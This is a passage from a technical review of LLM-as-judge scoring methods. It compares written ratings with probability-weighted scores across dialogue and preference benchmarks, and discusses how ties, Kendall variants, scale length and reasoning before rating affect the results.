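In tau-a, a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator, so it moves the correlation towards zero. In tau-b, ties make the denominator smaller, which offsets part of this effect.

Take four replies with invented scores:

| Reply | Human rating | Written rating | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2.9 |
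| B | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3.9 |

Of the six pairs, the written ratings put three in the right order and leave three tied. The weighted scores put five in the right order and one, A and B, in the wrong order.

| Measure | Written ratings | Weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 3 / 6 = 0.500 | (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.667 |
| tau-b | 3 / √(3 × 6) = 0.707 | (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.667 |
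| Spearman | 0.775 | 0.800 |

Weighting resolved two ties correctly and one wrongly, which raised tau-a and Spearman but lowered tau-b. Spearman and tau-b moved in the same directions in GPT-4's results.

The explanation from Liu and colleagues therefore works for tau-b but not for tau-a. Tau-a could fall only if weighting resolved more ties wrongly than correctly or reversed pairs that the written ratings had in the right order. The published numbers also look like tau-b. GPT-4's Kendall correlation is 89% of its Spearman correlation without probabilities and 81% with them. In the example, the corresponding figures are 91% and 83% for tau-b, and 65% and 83% for tau-a. Tau-b is also the default in SciPy, a common Python library for statistics.

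Ties also affect Spearman's correlation, which gives tied items the average of the ranks they share, so it doesn't necessarily show a judge model's true ability. Tau-b reduces the penalty for giving equal ratings to replies that the judge model can't tell apart, which is reasonable if a wrong order would do more harm than no order. When the task is to choose between two replies, a tie doesn't help, so tau-a is the better measure.

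Weighting improves tau-b only if it orders enough of the tied pairs correctly. Suppose the written ratings tie 30% of pairs and have a tau-a of 0.40, the human ratings contain no ties, and weighting breaks every tie without changing the order of the other pairs. Tau-b for the written ratings is then 0.40 / √0.70 = 0.478. To match that value, weighting has to order about 63% of the tied pairs correctly. If it orders only 58% correctly, it still adds information about the human ranking but lowers tau-b.

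Ties in the human ratings cause a different problem, because raters give many pairs of replies the same rating on a three-level scale, but two weighted scores are almost never exactly equal. *TrustJudge* offers a tolerance that treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a chosen amount. A paper that compares written and weighted scores should at least name its version of Kendall correlation and report the share of tied pairs.

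### How much of the mean's advantage comes from ties

Preference data make the effect of ties easier to measure because each item has a known winner. Wang, Zhang and Choi had judge models rate two answers to the same request on a scale of 1 to 9. A method earned one point if the better answer scored higher, half a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained specifically for evaluation, to judge 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges all agreed.

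The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. Some of these comparisons used prompts that showed the judge model both answers at once. In the 40 where the model rated each answer separately, as in G-Eval, the mean won 33 and tied one.

With prompts that asked only for a score, the accuracies were:

| Judge model | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
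| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Ties account for nearly all of this difference. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie earns half a point, the mean gains about 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 percentage points from these pairs, out of a total lead of 4.0. On the other pairs, the two methods' accuracy differed by 0.1 points. Reversals like the one between 3.10 and 3.40 above must therefore be either rare or wrong about as often as they are right.

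A longer scale might seem an easy way to avoid ties without using probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this by repeating the ratings on a scale of 1 to 99. The table shows the share of RewardBench pairs that ended in a tie:

| Score | GPT-4o, 9 points | GPT-4o, 99 points | Llama 3.1 8B, 9 points | Llama 3.1 8B, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 17% | 20% | 35% | 24% |
| Median | 17% | 9% | 29% | 11% |
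| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 16% | 3% | 26% | 7% |
| 1st percentile | 16% | 8% | 23% | 8% |

GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often on the 99-point scale than on the 9-point scale, probably because it gives round numbers more probability. On MT-Bench, after writing a short explanation, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and each number next to one only 0.002. The distribution then has many separate peaks, and the mode is the highest of them.

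A finer scale can also change the mode when the total probability of each category stays the same. Suppose a judge model gives "good" a probability of 0.45 and "excellent" 0.35. If a finer scale splits "good" into three ratings with 0.15 each and "excellent" into two with 0.30 and 0.05, the mode moves from "good" to "excellent", while the mean hardly changes. Wang, Zhang and Choi prove that dividing a continuous scale into whole numbers can shift the mode by an arbitrary distance, but the rounded mean by at most one point.

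This also suggests that developers who need whole numbers could round the mean as a compromise. On the 9-point scale, the rounded mean was more accurate than the mode in three of four tests, for example 75.0% against 72.2% for Llama on RewardBench.

### Risk-averse scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried two scores that penalise a reply if the judge model considers a low rating possible. One is the 1st percentile, the lowest rating at which the cumulative probability reaches 1%. The other is the mean minus the lower semi-deviation, which is like a standard deviation but counts only ratings below the mean:

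lower semi-deviation = √(Σ p(s) · max(mean − s, 0)²)

If a reply has a 0.5 probability of being rated 1 and a 0.5 probability of being rated 3, its mean is 2 and its lower semi-deviation is √(0.5 × 1²) = 0.71, so its risk-averse score is 1.29. A reply that is certain to be rated 2 has the same mean but keeps its score of 2. The penalty makes sense if a small probability of a low rating means that the judge model has detected a possible fault, such as an invented fact in an otherwise good reply.

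| Accuracy, 9 points | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4% | 83.4% | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| Median | 84.6% | 80.2% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| 1st percentile | 84.3% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% |

The risk-averse mean gained at most 0.6 points over the plain mean and lost 0.1 in one case, which is hardly worth the extra complexity. The 1st percentile performed clearly better than the median with Llama, but worse than the mean in every setting.

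RewardBench contains preference data rather than dialogue ratings, and nearly half of its pairs test mathematical reasoning or code, where one answer is often wrong. Every pair also has a winner, so a tie always loses half a point. In dialogue data, human raters often give two replies the same rating, so using the mean may help less. Tests on dialogue ratings are a better guide.

### Conflicts between scores and direct comparisons

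*TrustJudge* measures a different benefit of averaging, which is better agreement between a judge model's scores and its own choices when it compares two answers directly. A conflict occurs when the answer with the higher score doesn't win the comparison, or when two answers have equal scores but one of them wins. The paper uses questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

| Judge model | Written rating, 1–5 | G-Eval-style average | TrustJudge score |
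|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

The TrustJudge score is an average over a 100-point scale, converted back to the 5-point range. Most of the improvement comes from averaging itself, since the G-Eval-style average is at most 1.6 points behind. Part of it also comes from the definition of a conflict, which includes two equal written ratings whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so any method that produces fewer ties has an advantage.

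TrustJudge reduced conflicts but wasn't much more accurate. On the 5-point scale, its score was closer than the written rating to a human-verified reference score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge model. We would expect this from the theory of errors above. If the reference score is 4, a written 4 has no error, so an average of 3.8 can't be closer.

Developers who copy the formula printed in *TrustJudge* will also copy two errors. The paper describes applying softmax to the judge model's raw scores, which would give the renormalised average, but the printed equation applies it to the probabilities. On a 1–5 scale, a judge model that assigns all its probability to 5 would then give a score of 3.51, because softmax turns the four zero probabilities into weights of 1 and the probability of 1 into a weight of only 2.72. The conversion from 100 points also lacks an offset, so multiplying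 by 4/99 turns a score of 100 into 4.04 rather than 5. These errors may have little effect on a ranking, but they would invalidate a comparison with human ratings on the original scale.

### How many points the scale should have

Findings differ on whether longer scales improve written ratings. In *TrustJudge*, conflicts became less frequent as the scale grew from 5 to 10 to 100 points. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the mode was no more accurate with 99 points than with 9, and Lin and Chen found almost no average difference between 0–5 and 0–100 scales. The findings may differ partly because the *TrustJudge* prompt asks for an explanation before the score. When Wang, Zhang and Choi also asked for an explanation first, GPT-4o's ties fell from 13% with 9 points to 9% with 99.

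Scale length matters less for the mean. Going from 9 to 99 points left Llama's RewardBench accuracy at 79.3% and lowered GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 86.7%. Part of GPT-4o's drop may come from the limit of 20 listed tokens, because the listed ratings had a combined probability of only about 0.9 on the 99-point scale.

*JudgeMoE* gives the broadest comparison. It tests small open judge models with the ranges 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 on summaries, dialogue replies, explanations, chatbot answers and translations. Soft scores (means) correlated better with human ratings than hard scores (modes) in most of the runs where both correlations were defined. A correlation is undefined if, for instance, every item has the same score. This is more likely with modes than with means, so leaving out these runs probably favours the hard scores.

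No range was best overall, and each of the five came first at least once across 30 combinations of dataset and judge model. The better range could depend on the dataset even for the same judge. With Gemma 2 9B, 1–5 gave a higher correlation than 1–10 on Topical-Chat (0.468 versus 0.446) but a lower one on translations (0.141 versus 0.180). *JudgeMoE* also cites a 2026 paper by Li and colleagues whose title names 0–5 as the scale with the highest agreement between people and language models. Because the best range varied so much in *JudgeMoE*, it would be unwise to treat 0–5 as a general rule.

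Using human ratings to choose the range helps only slightly. For each of 24 combinations, *JudgeMoE* picked the scoring method that did best on one part of the data and tested it on another. The average Spearman correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.181 for always using the mean on a 1–10 scale and 0.149 for the mean on a 1–5 scale. Picking the best method for each combination from the test results themselves would have given 0.257, so the range that does best on one sample often isn't the best on another.

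For weighted scores, a scale of 1 to 9 is a reasonable default if the rubric doesn't need a description for every level. It has nearly as many steps as a scale of 1 to 10, and every rating is a single digit, which avoids 10 being split into two tokens.

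## Direct and weighted scoring compared on dialogue

Most of the evidence for averaging so far comes from judging summaries and pairs of chatbot answers. For dialogue, the closest comparison is by Vasselli and colleagues, who tested both methods with the same prompts on four judge models from 2023 and 2024.

### The same prompts, read both ways

With the main prompt, the model gives all the ratings in one output. The prompt defines each criterion, describes levels 1, 3 and 5 of the scale, includes the conversation and the reply, and ends with a form that has room only for scores. The criteria for DailyDialog are content, naturalness (labelled "grammaticality" in the prompt) and relevance, plus an overall rating. The criteria for Topical-Chat also include groundedness.

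In both versions, the final overall score is the average of the overall rating and the ratings for the separate criteria. A direct overall score on DailyDialog is therefore an average of four whole numbers. It can take 17 values instead of 5, so it produces fewer ties than a single written rating would.

These are the Kendall correlations between the final overall scores and the human ratings:

| Judge model | DailyDialog, direct | DailyDialog, weighted | Topical-Chat, direct | Topical-Chat, weighted |
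|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.418 | 0.393 | 0.445 | 0.460 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.514 | 0.488 | 0.440 | 0.452 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.473 | 0.474 |
| GPT-4o | 0.562 | 0.526 | 0.616 | 0.590 |

On DailyDialog, direct scoring does better than weighted scoring with all four judge models, by 0.020 to 0.036. On Topical-Chat, it does better only with GPT-4o. Weighted scoring is ahead with the other three, but by at most 0.015, which is too little to interpret with 360 replies. Vasselli and colleagues write that direct scoring is consistently slightly better on both datasets, but this holds for every judge model only on DailyDialog.

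Direct scoring has a clearer advantage on the separate criteria. It has the higher correlation in 20 of 28 combinations of judge model, dataset and criterion, including all eight for naturalness.

The wording of the prompt probably matters more than the choice between the two methods. An appendix gives the direct version of the same GPT-3.5 model an overall correlation of 0.422 on DailyDialog, compared with 0.508 in the main results. The figures probably differ because GPT-3.5 did better with a separate prompt for each criterion and the main results use those prompts. If so, changing the prompts moved the correlation by 0.086, while weighting the ratings moved it by 0.020.

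### Whether ties explain the lead of direct scoring

Vasselli and colleagues don't state which version of the Kendall correlation they used. If it was tau-b, which penalizes ties only lightly, direct scoring may lead only because it produces more ties.

The results for naturalness fit this explanation. With Mixtral on DailyDialog, the correlation falls from 0.463 for written ratings to 0.251 for weighted ones. If most replies are grammatical, most pairs should tie. Written ratings produce these ties, but weighted scores separate the replies by small differences in probability that may have nothing to do with grammar.

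The overall scores offer a rough check. They are averages of several ratings, so the direct version has fewer ties, and its lead should shrink if ties are the cause. On DailyDialog it does shrink for two of the four judge models:

| Judge model | Average lead of direct scoring on the three criteria | Lead on the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.106 | 0.026 |
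| GPT-3.5 | 0.047 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o | 0.035 | 0.036 |

So ties may explain much of the difference between direct and weighted scoring for Mixtral and GPT-3.5, but there is no sign of this for GPT-4o, and the pattern is reversed for Llama 2.

### GPT-4o's groundedness scores

GPT-4o's groundedness result on Topical-Chat is an outlier, with a correlation of 0.533 for written ratings and 0.132 for weighted ones. The other three judge models' correlations on this criterion change by at most 0.014. Vasselli and colleagues don't comment on GPT-4o's drop.

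Ties probably do not explain the drop in tau-b. If weighting kept the order of all untied pairs and broke ties no better than chance, tau-b could fall this far only if about 94% of all pairs were tied in the written ratings. GPT-4o would have had to give nearly every reply the same groundedness rating, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.533.

An error in reading the probabilities is more plausible. The program may have read the wrong position in the output, or tokens other than ratings may have had a large share of the probability at that position. The published formula doesn't renormalise, so it would not correct for the second problem.

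Such faults are easy to miss because the wrong numbers can still look reasonable. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined G-Eval's four prompts for summaries with seven models. The most probable token at the position where the program read the scores was never a permitted rating in the 44,800 cases. The resulting scores still correlated with human ratings at between −0.06 and 0.63, so some of them would have looked like scores from a working evaluator. A developer can catch this fault by printing the most probable token at the scored position for a few items.

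If GPT-4o's groundedness scores are faulty, they also affect its overall score, because groundedness is part of the average. Direct scoring's 0.026 lead on Topical-Chat may then come from this one criterion, and GPT-4o would no longer be a clear exception among the four judge models.

### Corrupted replies

Vasselli and colleagues also tested whether each evaluator prefers a good reply to a damaged one. For every conversation they took the original human reply and made 19 or 20 bad alternatives by rule. There were four kinds:

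- speaker labels: the original reply with "teacher:", "agent:" or "user:" in front of it
- static replies: fixed phrases such as "Hello" or "I don't know, what do you think?"
- ungrammatical replies: the original without punctuation, with its words in reverse order, or with only its nouns, for example
- repeated context: the previous message on its own, the previous message followed by the original reply, or, on Topical-Chat, the given fact

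The text defines the success rate as the share of cases in which the original scores higher, so 1 would be perfect, but in the table low values are best. The figures below follow the table. They make sense as the share of cases in which the original does not score higher, so a tie counts as a failure.

| Judge model | DailyDialog, direct | DailyDialog, weighted | Topical-Chat, direct | Topical-Chat, weighted |
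|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Weighting lowers the failure rate in 25 of the 32 combinations of judge model, dataset and kind of damage, leaves it unchanged in 4 and raises it slightly in 3.

For GPT-4o on DailyDialog, 6 of the 7 percentage points of average improvement come from speaker labels, where the failure rate falls from 27% to 3%. With written ratings, GPT-4o failed on 42% of the replies that began with "agent:" and 39% of those that began with "user:", but on only 1% of those that began with "teacher:". The first two labels are common in chatbot transcripts, so GPT-4o may have read them as part of the format.

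Since ties count as failures, part of the gain may come from tie-breaking alone. If all of GPT-4o's failures on speaker labels were ties, breaking them at random would halve the failure rate from 27% to 13.5%. The rate would stay higher if some of the failures were real preferences for the damaged reply. Weighting lowered the rate to 3%, so GPT-4o's probabilities must contain real information about which reply is worse. Even when it writes the same rating for both replies, the weighted score is slightly lower for the labelled one.

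For the older open models, weighting may have done no more than break ties. On speaker labels, Llama 2's failure rate fell from 32% to 18% and Mixtral's from 32% to 19%, but breaking ties at random could have reduced both to 16%. GPT-3.5 improved clearly in another category, repeated context on Topical-Chat, where its failure rate fell from 40% to 9%.

Counting ties as failures makes sense for a program that has to pick one of several candidate replies. But a speaker label in front of a good reply is a small formatting fault, and a developer who rates a chatbot's average quality may not mind if it leaves the judge model's score unchanged.

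Decimal scores alone don't make an evaluator robust. UniEval, the small trained evaluator, also gives decimals, but on DailyDialog it failed on 76% of the replies with repeated context. Correlation with human ratings doesn't guarantee robustness either. The direct versions of GPT-4o and an earlier GPT-4 model, gpt-4-0125-preview, have similar overall correlations on DailyDialog (0.562 and 0.560), but the earlier model failed on 64% of the replies with speaker labels.

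### Ranking the replies to one context

A comparison on Topical-Chat with smaller judge models favours weighting. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* gives results for G-Eval and for direct scoring with the same prompt. The Spearman correlations are:

| Judge model and method | Naturalness | Engagingness | Overall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, direct | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
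| Mistral 7B, G-Eval | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, direct | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B, G-Eval | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

G-Eval is at least as good as direct scoring in all six comparisons. Its largest gains are in engagingness, where it leads by 0.11 with both judge models, and in Llama 3's overall ratings, where it leads by 0.13.

To get these correlations, the program computes one correlation for the replies to each context and then averages over the contexts, rather than computing a single correlation over the whole dataset. Ties lower the correlation much more in such small groups. Suppose a judge model gives five of six replies a 2 and correctly gives the best one a 3. Its ratings contain no mistake, but if the human ratings put all six in a strict order, the Spearman correlation is only 0.65.

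This may explain much of the disagreement with the results of Vasselli and colleagues. They averaged several ratings for each direct score, measured Kendall correlation, and used mostly larger judge models. The two findings are compatible because weighting helps most when a small model ranks a few replies to the same context, rating each one once.

The direct ratings may also have been random draws rather than the most probable ratings, which would put direct scoring at a further disadvantage. The paper's test on news summaries shows the size of that effect, with a correlation of 0.09 from one sampled judgment per comparison and 0.37 from token probabilities.

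The paper's proposed method also uses probabilities, but of comparisons instead of ratings. The judge model first writes five example replies of increasing quality, then labels the reply being evaluated as better than, worse than or similar to each one. The score rises with the probability of "better" and falls with the probability of "worse". On Topical-Chat, the method averaged 0.30 with Mistral and 0.46 with Llama 3, nearly the same as G-Eval, although it needs five comparisons per reply as well as the examples.

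PairS-beam, which ranks replies by comparing them with each other, did better than all of these, with 0.38 and 0.49. But it doesn't give absolute scores, so a developer can't use it to find all replies below a certain standard.

### Predicting a user's satisfaction

Both comparisons so far concern single replies. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) compares the mode and the mean of GPT-3.5's score distribution on whole conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. GPT-3.5 rated how satisfied the user would be on a scale from 1 to 4.

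The comparison used two sets of conversations. In the synthetic set, a language model played the user, and 24 professional raters gave 250 conversations a total of 741 ratings. In the real set, 13 of these raters each talked with the chatbots and then rated their own conversations, 223 in total.

| Method | Synthetic, RMSE | Synthetic, Spearman | Real, RMSE | Real, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
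| Same score for every conversation | 0.82 | – | 0.82 | – |
| Mode | 0.984 | 0.161 | 1.186 | 0.123 |
| Mean | 0.856 | 0.217 | 0.901 | 0.141 |
| Calibration network, satisfaction question only | 0.801 | 0.196 | 0.784 | 0.218 |
| Calibration network, all nine questions | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.422 | 0.347 |

A lower root mean squared error (RMSE) is better. The mean does better than the mode on every measure. Its Kendall correlation is 0.168 on synthetic conversations and 0.138 on real ones, compared with 0.147 and 0.120 for the mode. Only the reduction in error is statistically significant, which fits the rule that the mean minimises squared error.

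More importantly, neither the mean nor the mode predicts satisfaction well here. Predicting the average rating from the training data for every conversation would give a lower error than either. Using the mean instead of the mode improves the judge, but its scores on this task still contain almost no information about satisfaction.

Hashemi and colleagues therefore use the score distributions as input for a small trained model, the calibration network. It works as follows:

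1. The judge model answers nine questions about the conversation in separate calls. One is about satisfaction, and the others cover qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations.
2. The program records the probability of every possible answer to every question, rather than one score per question.
3. A neural network with two hidden layers turns these probabilities into new ones, which predict how a particular human rater would answer. Each of its weights is the sum of a part that all raters share and a part that belongs to one rater.
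4. The predicted score is the mean of the new distribution for the satisfaction question.

The network trains first on the human answers to all nine questions and then only on those about satisfaction. The input probabilities are not renormalised, so the network could learn to give an answer less weight when the permitted ratings have little total probability. In practice, that total was always close to 1.

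With the satisfaction question alone, the network improves little on the constant score, and most of the gain depends on the other eight questions. On real conversations, leaving out the question about whether citations are present lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.350 to 0.075, whereas leaving out redundancy makes no difference. Removing the parts of the network specific to individual raters also lowers the correlation, to 0.198. Some raters are stricter than others, and the network can use this to predict individual ratings even without information about the conversation, but it doesn't help decide which of two chatbots is better.

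The published figures for the full network are inconsistent. Hashemi and colleagues note that it roughly halves the error of the constant score, and so explains about three quarters of the variance in the ratings. On the synthetic conversations, that would require a Pearson correlation of at least 0.87 (the square root of 0.75), but the correlation in the table is 0.401. This may be an average over raters or some other grouping, or one of the figures may be wrong. The gain is probably real, since both measures improved, but its size is uncertain.

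In another experiment, Hashemi and colleagues gave the network each rater's own answers to the other eight questions, and its Pearson correlation on real conversations rose to 0.717. So the questions cover most of what makes users satisfied, but the judge model answers them poorly. For redundancy, the mean of GPT-3.5's distribution correlated with the human answers at only 0.030. A stronger judge model might therefore help more than a better way to read the scores.

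### Studies that used both methods on different models or prompts

The largest early study, by Zhang and colleagues, looks like a natural place to compare the two methods because it contains both. It tested 30 judge models on twelve dialogue datasets in 2023. These are the average Pearson correlations of the best ones:

| Judge model | How the score was obtained | Single replies | Whole dialogues |
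|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Written ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over five runs | 0.554 | 0.644 |
| PaLM 2 | Written ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over five runs | 0.541 | 0.605 |
| Tulu 13B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.444 | 0.564 |
| Chimera 13B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.428 | 0.567 |

The written ratings did better, but they all came from commercial models, while the probability-based scores all came from open ones. Zhang and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities from the commercial models, and the open models didn't follow instructions well enough to write usable ratings. The scale and the number of criteria per prompt also differ between the two groups. Each written score is an average of five ratings, so it isn't a pure case of direct scoring either.

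Five of the six datasets of whole dialogues had no human ratings for the criteria in the study, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the dialogues, using the same prompt they gave to ChatGPT and PaLM 2. This may favour judge models that rate similarly to GPT-4. When only human labels are used, which leaves just FED for whole dialogues, ChatGPT's lead over the best open model shrinks from 0.077 to 0.032. For single replies, the lead stays about the same.

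Their test with damaged dialogues has a similar flaw. A judge model passes if its score falls by more than a fixed amount, between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the damage. But the same drop isn't comparable between an average of written ratings and a probability of "Yes", which may hardly change even when it ranks the dialogues correctly. Baize 13B, for example, had a respectable average correlation of 0.492 on whole dialogues, but detected only 0.9% of the damage.

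One of their findings offers a way to get finer scores without probabilities. For single replies, averaging a judge model's scores for the separate criteria gave a better correlation with the human overall ratings than the model's own overall score did. This held for all six judge models, for instance 0.564 against 0.542 for ChatGPT. For whole dialogues, the average was better for four of the six. The direct scores of Vasselli and colleagues benefit from the same kind of averaging, which may be one reason weighting added so little to them.

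Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, also describe both methods, for conversations in which a user wants to complete a task. They used a different prompt for each method, so any difference in the results could come from the prompts. The prompt for weighted ratings explains only the two ends of the scale, while the prompt for written ratings describes all five levels and lists evaluation steps.

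### DSTC12 and later work

In 2025, the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12) asked teams to rate whole conversations on ten criteria, including empathy, trust and curiosity. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the task and its results. The test set has 120 conversations between students and six chatbots. The students rated their own conversations, so each conversation has only one rating.

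The organisers limited the teams to open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Token probabilities are available for such models, but none of the entries in the overview used them to weight its ratings. In the baseline, Llama 3 8B wrote all ten ratings, each from 1 to 5, in one JSON object. This baseline beat both teams, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.168.

That average uses absolute values, so a correlation of −0.2 counts as much as one of 0.2. The organisers note that teams might have reversed some scales. But all three systems in the table below have negative correlations for skill, and a judge model that rates skilled chatbots lower than unskilled ones should not get credit for it. With the signs kept, the averages are lower and the two teams change places:

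| System | Average of absolute values | Average with signs | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.168 | 0.122 | 0.377 |
| Team 1 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.310 |
| Team 2 | 0.136 | 0.090 | 0.312 |

With 120 conversations, each correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 either way, so the ranking of the systems means little. It is more informative that all the results were low. The judge models also all made the error of favouring the chatbot Mistral, which the students ranked much lower. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, is unlikely to remove this kind of error.

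Team 1 also tried trained evaluators. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) report that a small regression model reached 0.79 for relevance on their validation data but −0.10 on the test set. Human relevance scores ranged from 0 to 100 in the development data, though most were between 6 and 10, and from 1 to 10 in the test set. The model's result probably fell because the development data mixed two scales and the model learned to recognise which collection a conversation came from. The team's prompted models scored lower on the validation data, averaging 0.22 in absolute value, and averaged 0.15 on the test set.

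The correlations on DSTC12 and on the real conversations in *LLM-Rubric* are much lower than those on FED, where LLM-Eval reached 0.714 for whole dialogues in 2023. In both newer sets, only the person who had the conversation rates it, so the ratings aren't averaged over several raters. A user's satisfaction may also depend on things the transcript doesn't show, such as whether the advice worked. The correlation therefore depends far more on the dataset than on whether the ratings are written or weighted.

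*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts user satisfaction from a model's hidden states instead of its rating token. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes internally before it produces a token. The method adds a positive and a negative prompt to the same conversation and subtracts one resulting hidden state from the other. It then converts the difference into a score between 1 and 5 with a regression trained on expert ratings of 700 conversations from a commercial chatbot.

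On these conversations, with training and test data kept apart, Qwen3-14B's scores reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 with the experts. The same model's written ratings reached 0.62, and those of the larger Qwen3-Max reached 0.73. Sun and colleagues didn't test probability-weighted ratings, so the gain could come from the continuous score or from the training on expert ratings. The training clearly matters, because alpha fell to 0.62, the same as for the written ratings, when they left out a step that gives very good and very bad conversations more weight.

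Sun and colleagues' results on HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot answers, show how much the assessment of written ratings depends on the measure used. For verbosity, Qwen3-Max's ratings had an alpha of only 0.15 but a Pearson correlation of 0.62. Alpha is lower when ratings are too high or too low, while Pearson correlation ignores a constant difference. Sun and colleagues attribute the low alpha to inflated scores. A developer could largely correct this inflation with a small set of human ratings, without access to probabilities or hidden states.

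## What changes when the judge reasons before rating

In most of the dialogue tests above, the judge model wrote its rating immediately. Many current models write an analysis first, and developers can't turn this off on some of them. The analysis can improve the rating, but it usually leaves much less information in the probabilities of the rating tokens.

### Analysing the reply and following general steps

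The judge's written reasoning is about one item, whereas G-Eval's evaluation steps are reused across items. For the reply about the Turing film, the judge might write that the reply accepts the suggestion to see a movie and names one, so it deserves a 4.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested the two separately. They had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) rate the Topical-Chat replies with five kinds of prompt, and averaged 20 answers at temperature 1 for each score. These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings, computed over the replies to each context and then averaged over the contexts:

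| Prompt | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with evaluation steps | 0.445 | 0.498 | 0.579 | 0.685 |
| Score only | 0.431 | 0.507 | 0.631 | 0.666 |
| Free answer | 0.572 | 0.523 | 0.676 | 0.747 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.610 | 0.771 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.573 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.725 |

The evaluation steps made little difference, and Chiang and Lee say that such steps often only paraphrase the criterion. Asking the judge to write an analysis before rating helped with naturalness and groundedness, but not with coherence or engagingness.

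Reasoning probably isn't the main cause of these gains. A rating given before its explanation can't depend on that explanation, yet rating first did about as well as analyzing first. The free answers also did well, although most of them contained only a number. Removing the instruction to give only a score seems to have been enough. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that will have to explain its rating gives one that is easier to justify, but they didn't test this.

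The paper's main results use correlations over the whole dataset, but their row for analysis first has the same four values as in the table above. All the other rows differ between the two tables, so one of the analysis-first rows is presumably a copying mistake. For groundedness, the other prompts range from 0.311 to 0.580 over the whole dataset and from 0.666 to 0.771 per context, so 0.725 looks like a per-context value. The increase from 0.311 to 0.725 in the main results therefore probably compares two different kinds of correlation.

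### Why the score distribution narrows

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text before it. If that text ends with "the reply ignores the question and deserves a low score", a low rating is almost certain to follow. A more favourable analysis may also have been fairly likely before the model began writing this one, but the probabilities of the rating token no longer reflect that.

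Suppose a judge model writes a favourable analysis of a certain reply 60% of the time and a critical one 40% of the time:

| Analysis | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 4 | 3.97 |
| Critical | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 2 | 2.03 |
| Both, weighted 60:40 | 0.388 | 0.030 | 0.582 | 4 | 3.19 |

After either analysis, the mean and the mode differ by only 0.03, so probability-weighted scoring gives practically the same score as direct scoring. Neither score is close to 3.19, the average over both analyses. The variance of the rating has two parts:

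total variance = average variance after an analysis + variance between the analyses' means

In this example, the variance of the rating is 0.932. About 97% of it (0.903) comes from which analysis the model happens to write, and the remaining 0.029 comes from the choice of rating after that analysis. A program that reads the probabilities after a single analysis does not capture the variance between analyses.

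The combined distribution may differ from the one the model would produce without an analysis. Writing an analysis can lead the model to identify a fault it would otherwise have missed, or to report one that doesn't exist.

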